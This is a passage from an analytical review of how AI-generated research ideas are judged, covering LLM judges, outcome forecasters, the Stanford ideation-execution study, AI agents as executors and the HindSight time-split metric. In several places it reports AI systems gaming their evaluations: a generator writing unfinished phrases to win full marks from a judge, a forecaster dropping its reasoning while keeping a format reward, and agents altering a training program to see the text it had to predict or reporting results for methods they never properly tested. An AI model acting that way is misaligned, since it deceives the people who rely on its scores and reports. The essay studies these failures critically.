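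Judging whether a mathematical problem is worthwhile is harder to automate. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) uses a language model as evaluator and tells it that problems linking two seemingly unrelated fields are often good. A system could pass that test by combining the vocabulary of two fields. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) acknowledges that a person often still has to judge whether machine-made conjectures are novel and significant, and reports that only about 420 of the 792 conjectures its system generated were unique. *In Reverie Together* (2025) presents four open problems from a program called TxGraffiti, but its authors picked them as the most enduring of hundreds, so they are weak evidence of the program's typical output.

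A more promising approach is to observe what mathematicians choose to highlight. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) does this using papers and formal libraries (collections of computer-checkable mathematics), and finds that mathematicians largely agree on what is interesting, though individual authors differ. If this is also true of open questions, part of the reason experts agree so little about AI ideas may be that untried methods are hard to judge. But the study covers theorems, and people may agree more easily about those than about unsolved problems.

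In AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, the nearest comparison is between methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares AI agents' methods for fixing known failures against a baseline of 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. People chose the failures and the benchmarks, so the agents never had to decide which problem was worth solving.

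## Language models as judges and forecasters of idea quality

The language models that judged bare questions in RQ-Bench hardly agreed with experts. Most developers of idea-generating systems still use such models to score complete ideas, because expert reviews are too slow and expensive to repeat every time a system changes. The Stanford system produced about 200 distinct ideas per topic. At that study's rate of $25 and 32 minutes per review, having experts review each idea once would cost about $5,000 and take 107 hours. Even the unusually elaborate LLM judge described in *SCHOLAREVAL* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) costs at most about $3 per idea, or $600 for all 200.

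### How developers set up a judge

In direct scoring, developers give a model the review criteria and ask for a score. Four models in *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) score 70 proposals this way, from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and then rank the proposals that address the same research question. The ranking is sensible because models tend to give everything similar scores. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a test in which three models scored hypotheses that scientists had rated, using the same rubric as the scientists. The models' scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale, and no model's scores correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any quality.

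Pairwise comparison avoids this bunching, but models often favor a proposal because of its position in the pair, so careful researchers run each comparison in both orders. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), LLM judges preferred a new system's proposals to those of an older system, Chain of Ideas, about nine times out of ten, though the strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the judges are.

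A judge can also search the literature before evaluating an idea. ScholarEval splits an idea into its methods, finds papers that used similar ones, and extracts their results as evidence for or against each method. It then compares the idea's claimed contributions with the abstracts of related papers and writes a review with citations. This should help most with ideas that resemble earlier work. Moussa and colleagues acknowledge that ScholarEval may misjudge a method that nobody has yet shown to work.

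### Better at papers than at ideas

Si and colleagues tested whether five LLM judges could distinguish the quarter of the Stanford ideas that experts had scored highest from the quarter they had scored lowest. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet making pairwise comparisons, was right 53.3 percent of the time, a little below the experts' agreement with one another. The worst, the automatic reviewer from The AI Scientist, was right 43.3 percent of the time.

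These differences are tiny. All five published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 60, which suggests that the test used 60 ideas and Claude got 32 right. With so few ideas, the test cannot distinguish Claude's accuracy from chance or from an expert's. But it shows that Claude was worse at judging these ideas than at picking out accepted conference papers, where it was right 71.4 percent of the time.

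The conference task was probably easier because those papers were written with hindsight and their reviewers agreed more with one another. The submissions and decisions were also public before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so the model may have seen some of them in training. One of the two sets of AI ideas consisted of Claude's own top choices, so it had less basis for distinguishing between them when it ranked them again.

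### When agreement reflects a shared bias

Si and colleagues warn that an LLM judge could match or exceed the agreement between experts and still be a poor judge, because it may be consistent about the wrong things. A simple model shows how. Suppose that each expert's score is

score = quality + polish + noise

where polish is how professional the proposal sounds and noise differs from one expert to the next. Let the three parts be independent, with a variance of 1 for quality, 1 for polish and 2 for noise. Two experts have quality and polish in common, so their scores correlate at

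(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5

Now take a judge that measures polish perfectly and ignores quality. Its correlation with an expert is

1 / (√1 × √4) = 0.5

This judge agrees with an expert exactly as well as a second expert would, although its scores contain no information about quality.

Recent claims that LLM judges have reached human level face this problem. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best LLM judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, which the paper treats as comparable. But an average of two experts is less noisy than one expert and so easier to match. A third expert who agreed with the others equally well would correlate with their average at

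0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63

The judges fall slightly short of that, though 50 proposals are too few to be sure. Some of the agreement may also come from distinguishing strong systems from weak ones, which is easier than ranking good ideas. Even so, these judges seem much better than those of 2024.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict citation impact made the same choice as human annotators in 46 of 60 comparisons between an AI idea and a reference idea. If both usually picked the AI idea, or both usually picked the reference idea, they would agree often even if neither could identify which individual ideas were good.

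A preference for machine-written text matters most when a judge compares AI with people. In an extreme case, *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, while the LLM judge gave them an Elo score of 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Judges can also favor models from their own family, although *IdeaScientist* found this bias to be negligible in its main judge, Qwen3.6-27B.

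### What newer benchmarks test

To test ScholarEval, Moussa and colleagues reconstructed 117 ideas from papers in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology. They extracted 1,076 comments about the ideas themselves from the papers' public reviews, and six experts checked these comments. Another language model scored how well ScholarEval's feedback covered each comment, from 1 to 5. The best version of ScholarEval averaged 2.77, compared with 2.28 for OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, the strongest alternative.

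That is a real improvement, but 2.77 is still below the middle of the scale. The measure also doesn't penalize bad objections, so feedback that raised every conceivable problem could score well. In a blind trial with 18 experts, ScholarEval's users rated its feedback as more useful and found more references they would use, 2.66 per idea compared with 1.09. A tool can help researchers in these ways without being able to identify which ideas are good.

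*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability more directly. The researchers reconstructed 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions, left out the results, and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The ground truth was the reviewers' soundness scores, excluding middling ones. The researchers also tried a strict prompt that told the models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong.

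| Average over 12 models | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy, weighting both groups equally | 58.9% | 58.2% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that the strict prompt made the models harsher without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 did best with the standard prompt, rejecting 64.6 percent of unsound proposals and approving 74.6 percent of sound ones. Its macro F1, which balances performance on the two groups, was 69.6 out of 100. With the strict prompt it rejected every proposal. ScholarEval, which searches the literature, still approved 65.7 percent of the unsound proposals when Ho and colleagues used it as a judge with a high pass mark.

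The models do detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent. Conference reviewers presumably object to subtler flaws.

However, the conference reviewers had seen the results and may have marked down designs for reasons that weren't apparent from the proposals. So 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Models using the standard prompt still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals these researchers called unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. Given how much the Stanford reviewers disagreed, GPT-5.4 could be close to human performance or well below it.

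The most recent benchmark, *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses published papers instead of ideas. Ten models scored 300 papers in six fields. The ground truth is an index of seven measures, including citations (29.5 percent of the total), the journal's prestige (15.3 percent) and the size and international spread of the team (10.1 percent). The best model, qwen-3.8-max, scored 51.8 out of 100 for accuracy, and its ranking of the papers correlated with the index at 0.55.

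It did so with tools that look up data about each paper, including its citation count, which is the largest part of the answer. Without the tools, it scored 28.1. On the index's three measures closest to originality, the models' scores had almost no correlation with the ground truth, with or without tools. Those measures are crude, relying on things like how many topics a database assigns to a paper, and this may partly explain the low correlation. A new idea has no citations or journal, so SciTaste-Bench is weak evidence about how well models would judge one.

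None of these benchmarks isolates the research question. ScholarEval checks methods and contributions, SoundnessBench takes the hypothesis as given, and SciTaste-Bench scores whole papers.

### Forecasting which method will win

Some researchers train models to predict experimental results instead of reviewers' opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that the same paper had tested on the same benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method won on more benchmarks, and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. Every test pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

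In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models on pairs from public leaderboards. The table gives the best of these trained models in each test.

| Test | Pairs | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, all published pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% | Untrained GPT-4.1: 51.9% |
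| Wen and colleagues, language processing | 45 | 64.4% | Majority of five experts: 48.9% |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | None |
| Mule and colleagues, language processing | 869 | 77.1% | GPT-5: 61.1% |
| Mule and colleagues, other fields | 705 | 49.1% | GPT-5: 46.0% |

Both teams showed each pair to the model in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25 percent, while one that guessed once and gave the same answer in both orders would score 50 percent. A model whose answer sometimes changed with the order would therefore need some skill to reach 51.9 percent, although Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. The experts saw each pair only once, so their chance score was 50 percent.

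Wen and colleagues' system judged 29 pairs correctly and the experts 22, a lead of only seven pairs that the paper describes as a large margin. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the experts' score to 27. Five specialists voting together did no better than chance on recent work in their own area. On the unpublished ideas from Stanford's follow-up project, the system was right 21 times out of 33. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

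The trained models may also rely partly on style. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest hundreds of features that might distinguish the methods their system preferred, such as being more specialized. Across the 289 features tested, the system's accuracy averaged 81.3 percent when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5 percent when it didn't, so the system relies on such features only in part.

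Mule and colleagues did not test human experts. Their main test used methods from the same years as the training data, so it is a weaker test of forecasting because the underlying model may have already read about some of the results. On a version of Wen and colleagues' test set, Mule and colleagues' best model scored 67.5 percent. They compare this with 51.4 percent for untrained GPT-4.1, but Wen and colleagues' trained system had reached 77 percent.

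Even a perfect forecaster of this kind would not measure whether a problem was worth posing. If an outcome is the sum of the question, the method, the worker and luck, then two methods tested on the same benchmark share the question, and subtracting one outcome from the other removes it:

outcome A − outcome B = (method A − method B) + differences in worker and luck

A forecaster could reliably predict which of two prompts would get a model to name more capital cities correctly, but this would not be evidence that anyone needed a better prompt for that task. Wen and colleagues also excluded papers about "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic, where the question is more likely to be the main contribution.

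### Optimising ideas against a judge

Wen and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward model, which means training an idea generator to produce ideas the system scores highly. A judge's flaws matter much more in this use than in occasional scoring, because the generator can learn to exploit them.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an idea's quality and its polish, which are independent and vary equally. If a developer generates 1,000 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score, its expected quality is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 if the judge measured quality alone. Selecting with the flawed judge still helps, but half of the gain in score comes from polish. Training the generator on the judge's scores can do worse, because the generator can change what it writes. If polish is easier to improve than quality, most of the gain in score will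 come from polish.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes an even easier way for a generator to get high scores from a judge. The judge compared each generated idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question. The generator began to write unfinished phrases instead of ideas. The judge completed them in its reasoning, found that the result matched the abstract, and gave full marks. The researchers had to rewrite the judge's instructions and have several models deliberate before scoring.

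Training a forecaster can go wrong in similar ways. Mule and colleagues rewarded one model for correct predictions and for formatting its reasoning correctly. The model stopped giving reasoning but still received the format reward. After they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version justified its choices by calling one method "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

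*DeepInnovator* (2026) tries to limit such exploitation by separating the score from the suggestions for improving an idea. This may help, but it cannot correct a preference built into the score itself. Testing the generator with a different LLM judge is only a partial check, since both judges may share the preference. A better test is to have experts not involved in the training do a blind comparison of ideas generated before and after it.

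## Scores before and after ideas are carried out

The most direct way to test a prediction about an idea is to carry the idea out. Si and colleagues did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the follow-up to their 2024 comparison of human and AI ideas. The AI ideas had scored higher before they were carried out, but their scores fell far more than those of the human ideas after researchers turned both into finished projects.

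### Turning 43 ideas into papers

Sixty-six researchers started the study and 43 finished it. Each named the topics they wanted to work on, and the organisers randomly assigned them an idea from one of those topics without telling them whether a person or Claude had written it. Researchers choosing their own ideas would probably have avoided the ones that looked weak. Nineteen of the finished projects used human ideas and 24 used AI ideas.

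These executors had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages, and they spent about 103 hours each. They earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and could publish the project as their own, which several did. Then 58 reviewers, who weren't told where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, based on both the paper and the code.

Executors had to change the ideas as little as possible. They could replace a dataset, a model or a metric but not the proposed method, and the organisers checked every change. Human ideas needed an average of 2.9 changes and AI ideas 3.1. Some changes were unavoidable because, for example, one AI idea relied partly on a dataset that doesn't exist. The organisers stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the executor had to make up the details of the method.

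Si and colleagues preregistered the study, recording its design and hypotheses in advance. This makes it harder to choose the best-looking comparison after seeing the data.

### How far the scores fell

The table shows average scores out of 10, with each idea as one data point.

| Score | Human, before | Human, after | Human, change | AI, before | AI, after | AI, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
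| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The ideation-execution gap is an idea's score after execution minus its score before. The average gap in overall score was −1.976 for AI ideas and −0.628 for human ideas. For effectiveness, it was −1.879 for AI ideas and −0.052 for human ideas. AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than human ideas' scores on all four measures.

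On the review forms, an effectiveness score of 6 before execution meant that a method had a decent chance of beating existing ones by a moderate margin on a few benchmarks. After execution, a 3 meant that the method mostly did no better than existing ones, and a 5 meant that the results were mixed. Reviewers had expected the typical AI idea to produce a moderate improvement, but it produced little or none. The human ideas didn't work especially well either, but reviewers had expected less of them.

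After execution, human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on all four measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point (p = 0.175 for the overall score). Si and colleagues also report an analysis that treats all 181 reviews as independent, in which human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. Treating the reviews as independent overstates the certainty of these results, and the analysis also uses one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily because they look for a difference in only one direction. Si and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the two groups would differ after execution, and they acknowledge that the study was too small to confirm it.

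It may seem odd that the falls differed significantly when the final scores did not. The reason is that the extra fall of the AI ideas is the sum of their lead before execution and their deficit afterwards. For the overall score,

1.35 = 0.79 + 0.56

Only the 0.79 is statistically significant on its own. For novelty, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.04 more than the human ideas' scores, but 0.87 of that difference only erased the AI ideas' earlier lead. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. It is much weaker evidence that AI ideas lead to worse projects, since the two groups may have been equally good all along.

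### Were the executed AI ideas lucky at first?

The AI ideas' scores might have fallen because the first scores were too high by chance. An unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one, since the luck that raised it is unlikely to recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and its likely size depends on which group of ideas the executed ones came from.

The 2024 study had two sets of 49 AI ideas: the system's top choices and the reranked ideas that Chenglei Si picked by hand. The paper on the execution study does not say which set supplied its 24 AI ideas, but the scores before execution give some evidence.

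| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 executed AI ideas | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| 49 AI ideas ranked by the system | 5.62 | 5.18 | 5.48 | 4.83 |
| 49 AI ideas reranked by Si | 5.78 | 5.45 | 5.57 | 5.32 |

On every score, the executed ideas are closer to the reranked set than to the system's own set. If they were a random selection from the system's own set, their overall average of 5.38 would be nearly three standard errors above expectation. If they came from the reranked set, a human expert, not just the AI, had selected as promising the ideas that later lost so much of their score. But neither set fits perfectly, because the average effectiveness score of 6.00 is about three standard errors above the reranked average as well. Executors' topic preferences may have affected which ideas they received.

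Suppose the ideas did come from the system's own set, which gives luck the most room. The reliability of the 2024 novelty ratings was about 0.4, so assume the same for the overall score. The expected fall is then the unreliable share of the distance from the group's average:

(1 − 0.4) × (5.38 − 4.83) ≈ 0.3

For the reranked set, the same calculation gives a fall of 0.04. Both expected falls are far below the actual fall of 1.98. Even if the first ratings had been pure noise, the expected fall back to the set's average would be 0.55. The human ideas had scored slightly below their group's average, so they should have risen by about 0.06. Regression to the mean therefore explains at most about 0.4 of the 1.35 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ones.

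This calculation accounts only for how chance affected which ideas researchers carried out. It does not account for a preference the first reviewers shared, such as a liking for unfamiliar terminology, because that would have raised the average score of the whole set.

### What reviewers saw the second time

Si and colleagues' main explanation is that the first reviewers had assumed the methods would work. One of them wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After execution, reviewers could see the results, and one gave an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low overall score because it barely improved on a simple prompt asking for empathy.

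The correlations fit this explanation. Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.642 with the effectiveness they expected before execution and at 0.654 with what they observed afterwards. They seem to have given effectiveness similar weight both times, although they could only predict it before execution.

Carrying out the ideas also exposed weak experiments. Reviewers criticized AI projects for comparing a method only with the simplest alternatives, using different metrics from earlier work, and needing a lot of computing. First-stage reviewers had hardly mentioned missing comparisons or heavy computing needs.

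Some AI ideas also received their first scores on the basis of proposals that included experiments nobody ran. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed having native speakers rate a model's answers, which one of the first reviewers thought could be a major contribution. The executor used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer named the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. Six AI ideas and no human ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' extra fall in overall score grew slightly, from 1.35 to 1.38, so the missing evaluations don't explain it.

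The fall in novelty scores for AI ideas is harder to explain, because the executors kept each proposed method and a method doesn't become less new by failing. The later reviewers could count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work, while the first reviewers' cutoff was July 2024. But the later cutoff also applied to human ideas, and their novelty score did not change. Perhaps the later reviewers gave disappointing projects lower marks for everything. Changes in an idea's overall score correlated more strongly with changes in novelty (0.809) than with changes in effectiveness (0.642), which fits this halo effect.

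The change of author may also have contributed to the fall in scores. Claude wrote the AI proposals, but a researcher wrote each finished paper. If Claude's wording made the proposals sound more original than their methods were, that advantage would have disappeared when a researcher wrote the paper. The study can't test this, because nobody rated a proposal that the executor had rewritten before running the experiments. Such ratings would be easy to collect and would show how much of the fall happens before there are any results.

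### One executor for each idea

Since only one person carried out each idea, a low score may reflect the idea or the person. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair on average, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular idea.

One of the human ideas, which shows how much the executor can matter, was to make a language model act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model detects questions on the forbidden topic and passes them to another component, which gives a random answer. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, a perfect system would therefore score about 25 percent, the same as guessing.

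With ordinary prompts, the system identified 67.1 percent of those questions and scored 31.7 percent (lower is better), worse than two simple existing methods at 26.7 and 29.7 percent. The executor then ran software that automatically tries different wordings of the prompts, a step the proposal hadn't mentioned. With it, the system identified 97.4 percent of the questions and scored 24.6 percent, better than both existing methods. Reviewers gave the project 5.3 overall, well above the average for human ideas. An executor who hadn't thought to use the software might have reported that the idea failed on this test.

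Executors of human ideas spent an average of 113 hours on their projects, while executors of AI ideas spent 94 but said they knew their topics slightly better. Si and colleagues attribute these differences to chance. Reviewers found the two groups' projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and rated the quality of their code the same. But AI projects scored lower for soundness, 4.73 compared with 5.38. The soundness score covered both the design of the experiments and how well the executor ran them, so a low score could reflect a badly planned idea or a hurried project.

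The 23 people who dropped out may also have biased the results. Si and colleagues say that all but the person with the vague idea left for personal reasons, but people whose experiments were going badly may have been more likely to leave and give such reasons. The published figures do not show how many of the dropouts had AI ideas. The true gap is probably larger than the reported one if most of them did, and smaller if most had human ideas, because the ideas left in the group that lost more people are probably better than those originally assigned to it.

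The change of reviewers and forms is a limited problem, because a harsher form or a stricter group of reviewers would lower the scores of both kinds of idea and leave the difference between the two drops unchanged. On the later form, reviewers judged each project as a short conference paper, which may explain why the human ideas' overall score fell although their other scores barely moved. Judging by the names in the acknowledgements, more than ten people also reviewed at both stages.

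### Early scores as predictions

In this study, ratings made before execution were little help in choosing which ideas to pursue, because they barely predicted which ideas would do better. The table shows the correlation between each score before execution and the same score afterwards.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
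| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Si and colleagues describe the −0.32 correlation for excitement as moderately negative, but none of the eight correlations is statistically significant. To be significant, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.40 with 24 ideas, or about ±0.46 with 19.

Noise alone would produce weak correlations here. Take a reliability of 0.4 for the scores before execution. Each finished project had about four reviews, so if the later reviewers agreed with one another only as well as the 2024 reviewers did, the reliability of the scores after execution would be about 0.56. Even if an idea's true promise perfectly determined the true quality of the project, the observed correlation would average only

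√(0.4 × 0.56) ≈ 0.47

If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed one would average about 0.24, which would usually be indistinguishable from zero in a study of this size. So expert ratings may still help predict which ideas will succeed, but these results provide no evidence that they do.

### Giving one question to several teams

The execution study is even weaker evidence about problem formulations, because each executor had to use the method that came with the idea. To measure a formulation, researchers would have to remove the method, give several teams the question along with its assumptions, scope and test of success, and let each team choose its own method. The 15-team psychology experiment on moral judgment and negotiation came close to this design.

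The Stanford ideas would not suit such an experiment well because their topics already specified the problems. Without the methods, many proposals on the same topic would contain nearly the same question. The experiment would need formulations that people and AI systems wrote with only broad guidance about the field.

Reviewers would score each finished project, ideally on whether the answer was worth knowing, regardless of how it came out. A score then has three parts:

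score = question + team + review noise

Here "team" includes the team's choice of method, its skill and its luck. Differences between reviews of the same project show the size of the review noise. Differences between teams working on the same question reflect both team effects and review noise. Differences between the questions' average scores reflect the effect of the question, plus any team effects and review noise that averaging has not removed.

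Suppose that four teams work on each question and each project gets four reviews. The teams' average scores for the same question have a variance of 1.5, and the averages for different questions have a variance of 0.875. The variance due to the questions themselves is then

0.875 − 1.5 / 4 = 0.5

If the remaining variance is 1 for teams and 2 for individual reviews, the reliability of one question's average score is

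0.5 / (0.5 + 1/*k* + 2/(4*k*))

where *k* is the number of teams per question. The costs in the table assume the Stanford rates for pay and reviews, or about $2,860 per project, and leave out computing.

| Teams per question | Projects for 20 questions | Reliability of a question's score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.25 | $57,000 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.57 | $229,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.77 | $572,000 |

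These variances are invented, so a real study would have to estimate them. If questions matter less than assumed here, it would need far more teams.

Using one team per question is better for finding out whether AI asks better questions on average. With these variances, a study that can pay for 80 projects could give each of 40 human and 40 AI questions to one team, and the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of 0.32. With ten questions of each kind and four teams per question, the standard error would be 0.42. Stanford's use of one executor per idea therefore made sense for its purpose. Several teams per question are needed to find out which questions are good, or how much the question matters at all.

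It would also help if every team worked on one human question and one AI question without knowing which is which. Analysts could then compare the two scores from each team, so a very good or bad team would not distort the result.

### AI agents as executors

Paying people for 100 hours of work per idea is expensive, so researchers have tried using AI agents instead. Si and colleagues described an early attempt in their 2024 paper. Their agent wrote code that ran, but it often skipped or altered steps in the proposed method or in the methods it was meant to outperform, and it sometimes computed the metrics incorrectly. An agent like this can report a result for an idea it never really tested.

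Models have since become much better at writing code. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the results of GPU experiments as feedback on ideas. A language model proposed changes to an existing training program, and either the same model or a different one wrote the code. The system then ran the experiments in parallel and returned a score for each idea. The two tasks were to train a small language model from scratch as quickly as possible and to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics within a fixed time.

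The experiment also measured how the same ideas fared with different executors, which the human study could not do. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out its own ideas for the mathematics task, 84 percent produced a valid result, compared with 42 percent when GPT-5 carried out the same ideas. On the other task, the figures were 90 and 78 percent. Someone who counted a failed run as a bad idea would have rejected at least twice as many of Claude's ideas with GPT-5 as the executor as with Claude.

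A completed run doesn't prove that the agent tested the intended idea. The system accepts the first version of the code that fits into the existing program, without checking whether that code follows the idea. During early development, the models several times changed the program so that it could see the text it was meant to predict. The researchers then locked the evaluation settings and changed how the program makes predictions during the final test.

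Letting models learn from the scores produced better methods. Over ten rounds, the models combined and varied their most successful ideas and tried new ones. Their best method raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the best student in a Stanford course with the same task. Training from scratch took 19.7 minutes, down from 35.9, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Some of the gain, including in the best mathematics method, came from carefully adjusting settings, so these scores don't measure the quality of new ideas alone.

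Using the scores to train a model raised the average score of its ideas but not the best score, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Ideas can score well after execution because they are easy to carry out, much as they can score well with experts because they sound new. This would lower the scores of ambitious questions most, since early attempts to answer them are likely to fail.

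Both tasks had a fixed goal and a number to improve, so the experiment only compared methods for solving a given problem. Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of automated alignment researchers with the ideas of 28 people has the same limitation.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents open questions instead. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, and the researchers who wrote the papers stated the questions without hinting at promising approaches. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time. The $3,000 is slightly more than Stanford typically paid a person to carry out an idea. A researcher who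 had worked on the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question as if for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own first approaches but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Reviews by other AI tools identified many of the flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program had nearly all the same problems.

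The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsh. But both agents raised many of the reviewers' objections in the final reviews of their own papers. Two questions are too few to support a general claim about agents, and stronger models have appeared since.

The significance score is the most relevant one for judging questions by their results. Both reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 out of 4 for significance, although the reviewers and their coauthors had thought the same questions worth months of work. A reader who saw only the agents' papers might have concluded that the questions were dull.

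This also limits the use of agents as a cheap substitute for the several teams needed to test formulations. Ten runs of one agent are likely to share the same weaknesses, so they are not ten independent attempts. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, most of the failures remained even after a switch to another company's model. If every agent abandons its boldest hypothesis after a few hours, questions that need persistence will score badly however many agents try them.

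## Comparing AI ideas with the papers that came later

In time-split evaluation, an AI system generates ideas from literature published before a cutoff date, and evaluators look for later papers that resemble those ideas. The method relies on research that other scientists have already done, so nobody has to rate an idea or run an experiment. This is useful because few researchers can afford to have hundreds of ideas carried out. The drawback is that a match shows only that somebody else had a similar idea, not that the idea was good.

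### How HindSight scores an idea

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) set the cutoff at June 2023 and had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. Each idea consisted of a problem and a proposed method. For half of the ideas, the model started from a published paper and could look up others from before the cutoff (retrieval). For the other half, it received only the topic's name.

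Jiang then collected 27,589 papers on the same topics from June 2023 to December 2025. Software converted the ideas and the papers' titles and abstracts into embeddings and found the 20 papers closest to each idea. A paper counted as a match if its similarity to the idea was at least 0.96. Each matching paper received a score:

score = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Here "citations" is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least-cited paper in the collection gets 0 and the most-cited gets 1. "Venue" is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match, or 0 if nothing matches.

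An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, also rated every idea out of 10.

| | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Average HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Median HindSight score | 0.403 | 0 |
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| LLM judge, overall | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| LLM judge, novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| LLM judge, expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| LLM judge, feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

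Jiang emphasises that the LLM judge's overall scores did not differ significantly between ideas written with and without retrieval (p = 0.584), while the average HindSight score was 2.5 times higher with retrieval. But the judge rated the ideas written without retrieval as more novel and more likely to have an impact, and those written with retrieval as more feasible. These differences roughly cancelled out in the overall score.

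Among the ideas written with retrieval, HindSight scores correlated at −0.29 with judged novelty. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never become real research. For the other 100 ideas, the correlation was −0.14 and not significant. Even a perfect judge of novelty might produce a negative correlation, because most papers build on earlier work, so an idea unlike earlier work has fewer later papers to match. The result therefore can't show whether the judge was wrong about novelty or HindSight gives novel ideas lower scores.

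### What the score consists of

The median score of 0.403 shows that citations have little effect on the score. A paper at a leading conference gets 0.4 for its venue, which leaves 0.003 for citations. Because citations have a weight of 0.6, such a paper has about half a percent as many citations as the most-cited paper in the collection. A paper from anywhere else would need two-thirds as many citations as the most-cited paper to reach 0.403, which can hardly be typical.

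The rescaling causes this because a few papers have far more citations than the rest, so dividing by the maximum pushes nearly all the others close to zero. If the most-cited paper had 10,000 citations, a preprint with 1,400 would score about 0.08, while an uncited paper at a leading conference would score 0.4. Using the logarithm of the citation count would reduce this problem.

In practice, then, HindSight mostly checks whether any of up to 20 similar papers appeared at a leading conference. Ideas written with retrieval had more chances to pass this test, because they matched 9.0 papers on average compared with 3.3 for the others. Dividing each group's average score by its share of ideas with a match gives

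0.297 / 0.81 ≈ 0.37 and 0.119 / 0.42 ≈ 0.28

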